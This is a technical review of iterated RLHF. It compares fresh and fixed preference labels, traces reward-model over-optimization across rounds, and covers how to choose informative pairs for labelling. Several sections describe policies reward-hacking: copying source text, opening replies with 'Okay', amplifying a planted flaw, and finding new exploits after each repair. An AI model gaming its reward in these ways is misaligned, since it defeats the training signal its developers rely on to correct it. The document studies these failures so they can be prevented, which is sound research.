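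The labels did not have to arrive immediately. When people replaced the synthetic oracle, they labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent trained for 12 iterations, or 1.2 million steps, in between. In most games the agents did about as well as with synthetic labels. The exceptions were Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, where the difference had more to do with what the annotators rewarded than with the delay. In Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, they penalized the agent for dying, which the game does not do, and it became passive.

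### Human labels on style and summaries

Ziegler and colleagues compared fresh with fixed labels, both from humans, by training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four language tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset.

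In the fixed condition, people labelled only the starting model's outputs. In the fresh condition, training began with $N_0$ labels and required $l(n)$ of them before the policy wrote its $n$th training response:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1-\left(1-\frac{n}{n_{\max}}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $N$ is the final number of labels and $n_{\max}$ is 2 million responses. Three quarters of the new labels were due by the halfway point, and only 1% in the last tenth of training. If the labellers fell behind, training paused. The researchers trained a reward model before the first response and retrained it 19 times, each time starting again from the original language model and using every label collected so far.

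On the style tasks, the timing of the labels made no clear difference. With 5,000 labels each, the fixed-label policy won 50% of comparisons with the fresh-label policy on sentiment and 48% on descriptiveness. The number of labels hardly mattered either. A policy with 5,000 fixed labels won 48% of comparisons on sentiment and 47% on descriptiveness against one with 20,000. The policies had moved a fair distance, about 10 nats on sentiment and 6 on descriptiveness, so the reward model must have generalized well enough over that range. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style tasks need little data because pretrained language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

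Summarization came out differently. For each pair of policies, labellers compared summaries of 1,024 articles or posts, three people to each, and the majority decided. The figures are the share won by the policy trained with 60,000 fresh labels:

| Opponent | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 fixed labels | 64% | 65% |
| 30,000 fresh labels | 40% | 62% |
| 15,000 fresh labels | 79% | 47% |

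The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for the first TL;DR comparison and doesn't explain the difference. The 64% figure is the one to use because it comes from the results table, which also describes how the researchers obtained it.

With 1,024 comparisons, the sampling error on a win rate is only about 1.6 percentage points. But two training runs with the same settings can turn out quite differently, and running each condition several times with human labellers would have cost too much. The other rows of the table suggest how large this variation is. On TL;DR, the policy with 60,000 fresh labels lost 60–40 to the one with 30,000. The extra 30,000 labels are unlikely to have made the policy that much worse, so most of the gap is probably chance. That gap is nearly as large as the 64–36 result in favour of fresh labels.

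The researchers give a similar warning about ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Fresh labels raised the average ROUGE score by about 3 points on CNN/Daily Mail, but they say this may be largely noise. The gain on TL;DR was 0.1 points. The best evidence that the human evaluation result is real is that fresh labels won by almost the same margin on both datasets, although chance alone would make them win on both a quarter of the time.

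Ziegler and colleagues had expected to need fresh labels, so they collected the fixed ones under the same pressure for a fast turnaround. Hurried labelling therefore can't have put one condition at a disadvantage. However, labellers from the same company supplied the training labels and judged the results, so a policy could win by suiting their habits. The winning policies copied most of their sentences straight from the source. But the researchers also looked at the outputs themselves and found that the fixed-label policy often wrote inaccurate summaries.

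### Why the researchers moved to batches

After this experience, the same team advised against labelling continuously, even though they believed fresh labels had been necessary for their best summaries. They gave three reasons.

Training with fresh labels was difficult partly because labelling, reward-model training and policy training all had to run together in one distributed system, and a bug in any of them stopped everything. The machine learning also became hard to debug, because nobody could adjust one component while holding the others fixed. The team often had to switch to fixed labels to find a fault and then switch back.

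The third reason, quality control, bears more directly on whether fresh labels help. The labelling company, Scale AI, checked its workers by mixing in test questions on which trusted labellers had already agreed. By the time a worker failed enough of these, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's answers. The test questions also used outputs from the starting model, so workers could not tell them from the real questions at first, but the two kinds came to look different as the policy changed. The checks were therefore least reliable late in training, when the policy had changed most. Ziegler and colleagues blamed the online set-up for their failure to notice that labellers were rewarding copying, and considered data quality the main limit on their results.

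Christiano and colleagues had encountered a simpler form of the problem. When one contractor didn't keep to the labelling schedule, the simulated robot made irregular progress. They also suspected that uneven labelling explained part of the gap between human and synthetic labels on Atari, because labels given in a burst all describe much the same stage of the agent's learning.

The alternative was iterated training, in which researchers collect labels in large batches and freeze the reward model in between. This leaves time to check the labels and lets researchers work on one stage at a time, but the policy trains for much longer between corrections. Ziegler and colleagues did not test batches against continuous labelling, but they cited a 2016 dialogue study by Li and colleagues in which the two performed similarly in simulation.

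### Weekly rounds with a chat assistant

Bai and colleagues collected comparisons in batches to train an assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held conversations with it and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies from scratch, and had the crowdworkers converse with the new policies. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks.

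They found two signs that their reward models became unreliable as scores rose. The reward models picked the human favourite less often when both replies in a pair had high scores. In a separate experiment, they split the labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against the first model, using the second as a check. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave the policy higher scores than the second did. This test probably understates the problem, since two reward models trained on similar labels can make the same mistakes.

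Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to a shortage of labelled replies with high scores. A trained policy could supply more of these replies for labelling, but it might produce much the same reply every time, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the data varied.

By the end they had three sets of comparisons. The initial model wrote the replies in the first. For the second they used rejection sampling, another name for best-of-$n$, usually with 16 replies from the initial model and an early reward model to choose among them. The third came from the weekly policies. The last column gives the accuracy of the final reward model, trained on all three sets, on held-out comparisons from each:

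| Source of replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Initial model with rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Weekly policies | 22,000 | none | 67% |

The final reward model scored each set of replies higher than the one before, but its accuracy fell from set to set. Bai and colleagues think accuracy fell because good replies are harder to tell apart, and they see this as a reason for optimism about further rounds. Accuracy may also have fallen because the weekly set was the smallest, which gave the reward model fewer examples of that kind to learn from. Another possible reason is that good replies tend to have similar scores, so a scoring error is more likely to change their order. Fresh labels can directly fix only the shortage of examples. Comparing this reward model with one trained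 without the weekly set, using the same test replies, would show how far they did so.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three sets to one trained on only the first two. But the preferred policy also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, including a reward model that could process twice as much of the conversation. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's replies and another on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixture. The paper shows the margin only as a plot of Elo ratings at different stages of training.

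Of the experiments that compare fresh with fixed labels, this one is the best guide to current practice because people both supplied the labels and judged the results, the model was about 70 times the size of the GPT-2 version in the earlier study, and the task was open-ended conversation. The mixture replaced about 29,000 of the 44,000 comparisons on the initial model's replies with later ones and still did better. Since the totals were equal, its advantage can't have come from having more labels.

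The experiment doesn't show which of the later comparisons produced the gain. Only a third of the mixture came from trained policies. Another third came from rejection sampling, which stays close to the initial model with 16 replies. If the rejection-sampled comparisons produced most of the gain, then labeling better replies is what helps, and a developer could get those replies without further rounds of policy training. A third run, on equal parts of the first two sets, would have settled this.

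Even so, the rejection-sampled labels differed from ordinary fixed labels because an early reward model had chosen the replies. People were therefore judging replies that model overrated as well as ones it rightly preferred, which is much of the reason to label a trained policy's output. The experiment is good evidence that labels collected later, on replies the reward model favours, are more useful than the same number of labels on ordinary replies, but weaker evidence that the replies have to come from the current policy.

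The crowdworkers and the prompts also changed along with the labels. The researchers did not keep the same pool of crowdworkers throughout and thought its quality had probably improved, so some of the advantage of later labels may come from better labellers. Each policy's training prompts were the conversations in its own comparison data, plus some that a model had generated. In the later data, better assistants had written the earlier turns. Training on these conversations may have better prepared a policy for the evaluation, in which the models being compared wrote every reply.

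This worry has empirical support, because Bai and colleagues found that a change of conversations accounted for much of another discrepancy. They compared crowdworkers' ratings of their final policy during training with the reward model's predictions. Even after five weeks of fresh labels, the reward model predicted considerably more improvement than people saw. Much of the gap disappeared when it scored the crowdworkers' conversations instead of a held-out set of prompts. The rest remained, which suggests that the new labels had reduced the reward model's errors without removing them.

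All of this concerns helpfulness. The team collected no harmlessness comparisons from the weekly policies, although its clearest case of over-optimization, the policies that kept recommending therapy, involved harmlessness. More labels of the same kind might not have helped. Crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two replies, to explore how badly the assistant might behave. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but its training data had few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues concluded that they needed to ask crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead.

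### Repeated collection as standard practice

Other developers adopted repeated collection without a controlled test. Stiennon and colleagues, whose team overlapped with that of Ziegler and colleagues, followed the advice to use batches and produced far better summaries. But they also used larger models and supervised their labellers much more closely, so their success doesn't show how much the batches contributed.

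"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" measured over-optimization with human judges. The researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by the Reddit posters. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse, until the reward model's predictions and the labellers' preferences moved in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall in simulation. The result shows the risk of continuing to train against an old reward model.

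The same study suggests that a measure of quality can become less useful as a policy improves. ROUGE agreed with the labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the supervised baseline, but on pairs from policies trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The reward models, whose training data included labels on summaries from such policies, agreed with labellers on 62% of those pairs. This comparison at best suggests that fresh labels help, because reward models learn from human judgements and ROUGE doesn't, so they might have done better than ROUGE even with older labels.

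*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open-weight chat models, describes repeated collection on a much larger scale. Annotators supplied more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. Before training each new version, Meta collected comparisons of responses from the latest versions. Its stated reason was that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade if it isn't trained on the kind of responses the newer models produce.

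The reward models and the chat models both improved over the course of the project. The weekly improvement can't be credited to fresh labels alone, because each batch also increased the total number of labels, and accuracy was still rising with the amount of data when collection ended. Meta also kept older public preference datasets in the mixture, since they did no apparent harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit.

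*Llama 2* also reports a drawback of relying too heavily on recent output. For the early versions, Meta fine-tuned each new model only on the best responses of the version before it. The third version was worse than its predecessors at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this. The problem came from the responses the policy trained on, not from the labels, but it is a reason to keep old data when adding new.

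A search found no controlled comparisons from 2025 or 2026 that used human labels, so the main evidence from human labels is still Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 study and Bai and colleagues' 2022 study. Both used reward models built on language models far weaker than today's. A stronger reward model might generalize well enough to make fresh labels less necessary, as seems to have happened on the style tasks, but a stronger policy can also produce responses that are harder to judge. Neither study can show which effect is larger now.

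## Retraining the reward model over several rounds

Most of the evidence on how to organize rounds of iterated training comes from simulation. In each round, a developer must decide whether to train the next reward model on all the labels or only the newest, whether to score responses with earlier reward models as well as the newest, and whether to start the next policy from the last one or from the reference policy. Bai and colleagues, in their weekly rounds, kept all the labels and trained each new policy from scratch. The theoretical version of iterated training in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* also refits the reward model to every label collected so far.

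### A prediction from the single-round curve

Gao and colleagues used their curve for one round of reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d(a - b\ln d)$, to predict what several rounds would achieve. Suppose that $k$ rounds each move the policy a distance of $d/k$, with a new reward model for each. Every round then gains $(d/k)(a - b\ln(d/k))$, and the total is

$$R_k(d) = k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

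Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ shorter rounds increases the gain by $b\,d\ln k$ over one long round. At the distance where a single round has lost all its gain, four shorter rounds would produce 3.8 times the largest gain a single round can reach.

The formula also implies that the best result of $k$ rounds is $k$ times as good as the best result of one, because each round can add the same maximum gain. It therefore predicts no diminishing returns, provided that the policy can keep moving further from its starting point.

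That optimism comes from the assumptions. The most demanding is that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, so each new reward model is as reliable around its own starting policy as the first was around the reference policy. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was less accurate on replies from later policies, which gives reason to doubt this. Each round also needs its own labels, so the formula compares $k$ sets of labels with one.

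The other assumption is that distances, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, add up. Gao and colleagues based this on their observation that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there is no KL penalty. The formula must also fail for large $k$, since it implies an unlimited gain from dividing a fixed distance into ever smaller pieces. Even where the formula holds, new rounds don't affect the losses reflected in $a$, such as losses from random noise in the scores. Gao and colleagues left testing the prediction to others.

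### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the first systematic study of over-optimization across rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. They trained a new proxy reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, on these labels. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO, with a very weak KL penalty. Most results are averages over eight runs of four rounds each.

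After one round, the policy did well at first, but its gold score then collapsed and was negative beyond about 200 nats from the reference policy. The policies in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks moved only 6 to 10 nats. By the fourth round, when the policy restarted from the reference policy, every method of combining labels kept the gold score positive even beyond about 200 nats.

Training the reward model on all the labels so far worked better than training it on only the newest labels or on a fixed-size sample from all the rounds, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. This ranking had already appeared in the second round.

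Combining old and new reward models made less difference. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. With the smaller reward models, averaging did not clearly beat using the newest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked much better, and by the fourth round these methods came close to keeping all the labels. However, averaging scores requires running every old reward model during policy training, while keeping old labels only makes the reward model slower to train.

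For most methods, improvement slowed after three rounds, partly because the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed and left less to correct. But some over-optimization remained after four rounds with every method the researchers tried. The slowdown also contradicts the simplest reading of Gao and colleagues' formula, though the experiment was not a clean test of it because the best method restarted the policy each round, whereas the formula assumes that each round continues from the last.

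### Mismatch that average scores hide

Comparing average proxy and gold scores can make a reward model look better than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of scores, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They first rescaled each reward model's scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that a reward model with a different scale or starting point would not count as wrong. Then they calculated

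$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[g(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[g(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[g(u,v)]$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are proxy scores, $v$ and $v'$ are gold scores, and $g$ measures how similar two scores are, with a value near 1 when they are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. If the two distributions are the same, scores from different reward models are as similar as scores from the same one, and the result is zero.

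Suppose the gold model scores most responses slightly above average and a few very low, while the proxy spreads its scores evenly. After rescaling, the two sets of scores have the same mean and variance, but the MMD between them is positive. Such differences at the extremes matter most under optimization.

In Wolf and colleagues' runs, the MMD fell as the policy's responses became more like those in the reward model's training data, and rose again as they became less like them. This rise occurred in every round but was steepest in the first. New labels therefore extended the range over which the reward model was reliable, but did not make it reliable everywhere.

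MMD can also miss errors, because it compares the two collections of scores rather than the two scores of each response. A proxy that produced the correct collection of scores but assigned them to the wrong responses would have an MMD of zero.

### Where to restart the policy

Restarting from the reference policy gave the best results. It discards the bad behavior the last policy learned, and the new policy trains from the beginning against a reward model that has been trained on examples of that behavior. But it also discards the good behavior, which has to be relearned every round, so with a fixed amount of training per round the policy may never become much better than earlier ones.

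Continuing from the last policy avoids this waste, but it performed badly. Policies that over-optimized in the early rounds got worse in the second and did not recover, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, meaning the policy's responses had become much less varied. If a policy answers a prompt in nearly the same way every time, even a perfect reward model can do little to improve it, because the responses being scored barely differ.

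A compromise is to start between the two. Wolf and colleagues set the starting weights for round $k$ to

$$\pi_k^{\mathrm{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\mathrm{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}$$

where $\eta$ controls how much of the last round's training to keep. On average, this method improved steadily over the rounds, and more so with the larger reward model, but it could not rescue the runs that had over-optimized most. One possible reason is that the KL penalty in each round measured distance from the new starting point, so nothing pulled the policy back towards the reference policy.

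These results probably make continuing look worse than it has to be. All the policies trained for 6,000 steps, long enough for the first-round policy to collapse. The case for continuing depends on stopping each round before quality falls, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart from the reference policy. A fairer comparison would stop each method at its best point, although finding that point requires some measure of true quality.

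### New labels or more labels

By the fourth round, a reward model trained on everything has seen four times as many labels as the first one, and more labels help even when they all come from the reference policy. Some of the improvement over the rounds must therefore come from quantity. Because two of Wolf and colleagues' methods kept the number of labels constant, it is possible to separate the effects to some extent:

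| Reward model | Labels | Policies that wrote the responses | Policy's gold score beyond 200 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000 | Reference policy | Negative |
| Fourth round, newest labels | 1,000 | Third-round policy | Positive |
| Fourth round, sample | 1,000 | All four so far | Positive |
| Fourth round, all labels | 4,000 | All four so far | Positive, with the best results at 50–200 nats |

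In all four cases the policy started from the reference policy. The first two rows use the same number of labels but differ in the source of the labelled responses, so the number of labels can't explain why only one policy collapsed. Fresh labels seem to have been enough to prevent the collapse, while more labels improved the results at moderate distances.

The sample did slightly better than the newest labels alone, although it contained fewer new labels, so the old ones were evidently still useful. A reward model trained only on a late policy's responses may become less accurate at ranking ordinary responses, which a restarted policy produces again early in training.

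This is better evidence for fresh labels than most of the human experiments provide, but it has limitations. Wolf and colleagues had only enough computing time for four runs, instead of eight, of the version with only the newest labels. They also didn't train a first-round reward model on 4,000 labels from the reference policy, the obvious way to judge what 3,000 later labels add. Starting with only 1,000 labels may also have made the later ones look more useful than they would be in a larger project. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 labels, so adding 3,000 labels to 1,000 may have helped much more than adding 3,000 to 40,000 would.

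Part of the benefit may not require new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits the reward model to the same labels several times during training, using importance weighting to give more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy would be likely to generate. Its policies reached a higher final reward than ordinary PPO, which stopped improving early. This suggests that fitting the reward model more closely to the kinds of responses the policy currently generates helps even without new labels. Reweighting can't help, though, with kinds of responses that are missing from the old data.

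### When both responses share the flaw

No one appears to have repeated Wolf and colleagues' full comparison with larger models, but *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) applied that study's most successful recipe to a policy with 7 billion parameters. The researchers had deliberately trained this policy so that its better responses tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels. When two responses were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without the word 79% of the time. But the policy's responses that contained the word tended to be better, so only the preferred response contained it in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.1%.

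In the first round, the share of responses containing "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%. Hahm and colleagues then ran four more rounds. In each, they used the best policy so far to generate responses to 2,560 new prompts, added the new labels to the old ones, and restarted training from the initial policy. The second and third rounds amplified the word about as much as the first. The rise slowed in the fourth round and largely stopped in the fifth. By then the policy's overall quality was also improving more slowly.

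The delay follows from how reward models learn from pairs. Suppose the learned score is $q(y) + c\,f(y)$, where $q$ measures quality, $f$ is 1 if the response contains "AI" and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the undeserved bonus for the word. The gap between two scores is then

$$s_1 - s_2 = q(y_1) - q(y_2) + c\,\big(f(y_1) - f(y_2)\big)$$

If both responses contain the word, $c$ cancels, so the label provides no evidence about whether the bonus is too large. After the first round, nearly every new pair was of this kind. The new labels therefore weakened the bonus mainly by diluting the old pairs that had created it.

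The same thing can happen with a plainly bad response. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the overrated C makes up 46% of the responses at $\beta = 0.5$, and half of all pairs compare C with a different response. At $\beta = 0.25$, C makes up 99.7% of the responses, and only one pair in 200 compares it with a different one. Labeling responses from a moderately over-optimized policy is therefore far more useful than labeling responses from one that has collapsed. This is a reason to keep rounds short, or to pair the current policy's responses with those of an earlier policy.

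Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the flaw into their policy, and they don't know whether such a strong link between a flaw and quality arises in ordinary training. Their labeller also only mildly disliked the flaw, so a strong correction was unlikely.

### One exploit replacing another

After new labels correct one error in the reward model, the policy may learn to exploit another. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a 35-billion-parameter policy that plays a counsellor. Its reward model was trained on about 30,000 pairs based on clinical psychologists' annotations. Over 200 training steps, the reward kept rising, but the policy's score on a separate counselling benchmark, marked from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from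 almost zero to about 60%.

In a parallel run, another language model read samples of the policy's replies and listed 20 bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. These included asking several questions at once, lecturing on psychology unprompted and reassuring patients about worries they hadn't mentioned. Baldo and colleagues used the list to build about 15,000 extra pairs, in which the preferred reply had none of the habits and the rejected reply had at least one. They added these to the original pairs, retrained the reward model and trained a policy against it.

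The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the policy's unwanted behaviors in this run were different from those in the first. Retraining had apparently corrected many of the errors it targeted, but the policy now exploited others. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, so the usual test did not show that its errors had changed.

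This is the most direct evidence that one exploit can replace another in a large model, but an AI judge, rather than people, decided which replies in the extra pairs had the bad habits. The researchers also required the preferred replies to score in the top quarter according to the original reward model, to make sure they were good. Any other feature that the original model overrated would then tend to be common in the preferred replies, and retraining could have strengthened the model's preference for it. Psychologists comparing the same replies might have rejected some for faults that nobody had listed.

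Repeated repairs may make exploits less rewarding even though new ones keep appearing, at least when each repair responds to a deliberate search. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) tested this for rewards based on written criteria. One model searched for bad answers that scored well, the system rewrote the criteria to exclude them, and the search began again. After the first rewrite, the search found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. But the exploits' average score advantage over honest answers shrank from 0.43 to 0.01 as the rewriting continued.

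A longer experiment was less encouraging. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) had models look for loopholes in simulated systems of rules, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, and patched the rules after each discovery. Loopholes were still accumulating after 100 rounds. Many patches had addressed the visible symptom rather than the mechanism, so later loopholes often used the same basic trick in a form that complied better with the patch's wording. Neither experiment used a reward model trained on preferences, but retraining one carries the same risk. For example, if labelers mark down replies that open with "Okay", the reward model may learn about that word without learning anything about filler.

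### Whether repeated rounds settle down

Ideally, retraining would reach a point where the policy optimizes against a reward model, labellers judge the results, and the refitted reward model is unchanged. Wolf and colleagues note that a known theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Policy training generally breaks this condition, since a small change in scores can change which response scores highest. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining will converge, although it still may.

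A real cycle is possible when preferences are circular. Suppose labellers usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because different qualities stand out in each comparison. If the current policy mostly writes A, C is most likely to win a comparison. Once the policy mostly writes C, the likely winner is B, and then A again. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can oscillate like this when each round makes large updates and draws its pairs mainly from the current policy. With consistent preferences, the same settings can instead make the policy collapse onto a few responses. The paper also identifies settings under which training is sure to settle.

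The analysis covers DPO and a related method, with a reference policy that can change between rounds. A reward model that gives each response one score can't represent circular preferences, so it would have to learn some compromise among them.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a different danger, in which retraining on a policy's exploits makes the reward model's errors worse. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $\phi^*(\theta)$ the reward model's parameters after retraining on that policy's responses, and $J$ the policy's objective. The full effect of changing the policy is

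$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second term accounts for how current responses change the reward model when it is retrained. Gauthier and colleagues approximate this term with a correction that lowers the reward for responses the current reward model scores too highly, because retraining will probably lower their scores.

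In a small simulation without the correction, the policy approached the best output and then drifted away, even though the reward model kept receiving accurate feedback. The drift was more likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model did much better. The reward model also learned from only the 50 most recent outputs, five of them new each time, so it soon lost what it had learned about earlier behaviour. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that keeping old data would have helped.

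Gauthier and colleagues also tested the correction on a language model with 1 billion parameters. Against ordinary iterated training, the version that uses the true preferences won 63% of decided comparisons, and a version that does not need them won 55%. The correction therefore helped, but these results do not show that ordinary training had collapsed, because the comparison did not include the starting model. Asghari and colleagues, using labels that arrived throughout training, did see earlier online algorithms improve for a number of batches and then fail. A small change to the policy update prevented this failure.

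How soon a retrained reward model needs replacing is another open question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, found a way to predict a new reward model's effect from the current policy's responses. They scored each response with the old and new reward models and calculated the change, $\Delta r$. They also measured how far the old proxy score exceeded a gold score, a gap they call $\rho$. If the responses with the largest gaps are also the ones whose scores rise most, the new reward model should make exploitation worse:

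$$\Delta\rho \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(\rho, \Delta r)\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}_x$ is the covariance across responses to the same prompt, and $\kappa$ depends on the amount of training. In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, this formula ranked a set of artificial changes to the reward model almost perfectly over the first 30 training steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the ranking had reversed, apparently because some policies had moved further than others. Genuine upgrades to the reward model kept their order, but Wang and colleagues tested only three.

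## Choosing which responses to label

Most of the experiments so far labelled whatever pairs of responses the policy happened to produce. A label costs the same whether or not it improves the reward model, and random pairs tend to become less informative as training narrows the policy. One label changes the reward model's parameters in proportion to

$$\nabla_\phi \log\sigma(s_w - s_l) = (1-p)\,\big(\nabla_\phi s_w - \nabla_\phi s_l\big)$$

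where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and $p=\sigma(s_w-s_l)$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the labeller made. If the two responses are nearly identical, any change in the parameters moves both scores together, and the difference in brackets is close to zero. If the reward model was already almost certain of the choice, $1-p$ is close to zero. A useful pair therefore differs in some respect that the reward model can't yet judge.

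Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Having people choose between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." reveals almost nothing about what they want, whereas having them choose between "positive" and "Neutral" shows which answer they consider correct.

### Responses the policy never tries

Fresh labels tend to correct the reward model's scores for responses it overrates. But good responses that it underrates become rarer, so nobody labels them and the error remains.

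Passive exploration relies on the policy's own randomness to produce new responses. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail even with fresh labels. Its example is a prompt with two possible responses and a policy retrained with DPO after every new comparison. If $\beta$ is below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which every policy in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds can fall at least 0.125 short of the best value of the KL-penalized objective. That is 259 rounds at $\beta=0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. The probability of this failure does not vanish as $\beta$ shrinks.

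The number is so large because, when the penalty is weak, the policy can gain by switching to very rare responses. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability $q$ incurs a penalty of $\beta\ln(1/q)$. At $\beta=0.01$, the penalty is only 0.12 for a response that the reference policy writes four times in a million, so that response is the best choice if its reward is more than 0.12 higher than any other's. But a labeller would have to read about 250,000 responses from the reference policy before it was likely to appear.

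This result is a worst case, since a policy can often reach a good response in small steps. It matters more for tasks like mathematical proofs, where a nearly correct attempt may look no better than one that is far off.

### An ensemble of reward heads

If a policy can generate several responses to each prompt, the training system can choose which two to send to the labeller. The usual way to find an informative pair is to train several reward models from different random starting points and look for responses they score differently. The models tend to give similar scores to responses like those in the labelled data and different scores to other responses. Some developers also use these differences to keep a policy away from responses whose reward is uncertain.

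Disagreement between models is different from a predicted tie. If every model gives the first response a 50% chance of winning, people probably have no clear preference, and another label would add little. If half the models predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 instead of zero, and either label will be evidence against half the models.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used uncertainty of this kind to train a reward model with far fewer labels. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, picks two versions of the reward model at random, and the labeller compares each version's highest-scoring response. The language model that wrote the responses stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test what happens when the policy changes.

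Asghari and colleagues, from the same group at Google DeepMind, did test this. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. They trained on 200,000 prompts, on subjects from coding to reading comprehension, in batches of 64 with one label per prompt. The labelling simulator, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored both responses and chose between them at random using the Bradley-Terry probability, so it sometimes chose the one it had scored lower.

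They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Pair sent for labelling | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random responses from the starting policy | Fit the reward model to all the labels, then train the policy |
| Periodic | Two random responses from the latest policy | Every 400 batches (25,600 labels), restart both models and train them on all the labels so far |
| Online | Two random responses out of 16 from the current policy | Update both models after every batch |
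| Information-directed | The two responses out of 16 whose predicted preference varies most | As for online, plus updates to the ensemble |

The information-directed algorithm adds 100 small heads to one model instead of training 100 complete reward models. Together, the heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters. Each head computes its own score from the same internal representation of a response, using one network with fixed random parameters and another that learns from the labels. The second network learns to correct for the first where there are labels. Elsewhere, the random differences remain, so the heads disagree.

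Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head $z$ predicts how likely the first response is to win, and the algorithm chooses

$$(y_1^*,y_2^*)=\arg\max_{y_1,y_2}\ \mathrm{Var}_z\Big[\sigma\big(r_z(x,y_1)-r_z(x,y_2)\big)\Big]$$

The water-intake pairs are the lowest-variance and highest-variance pairs for that prompt. But the researchers produced them with the ensemble's initial parameters, before training it on any labels. The pairs show that the rule picks responses that differ in content, which is useful, but they don't show that it can find the reward model's mistakes.

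The change to the policy update that kept online training from collapsing is simple. Let $p$ be the reward model's probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. The update multiplies the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)$ by

$$p-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

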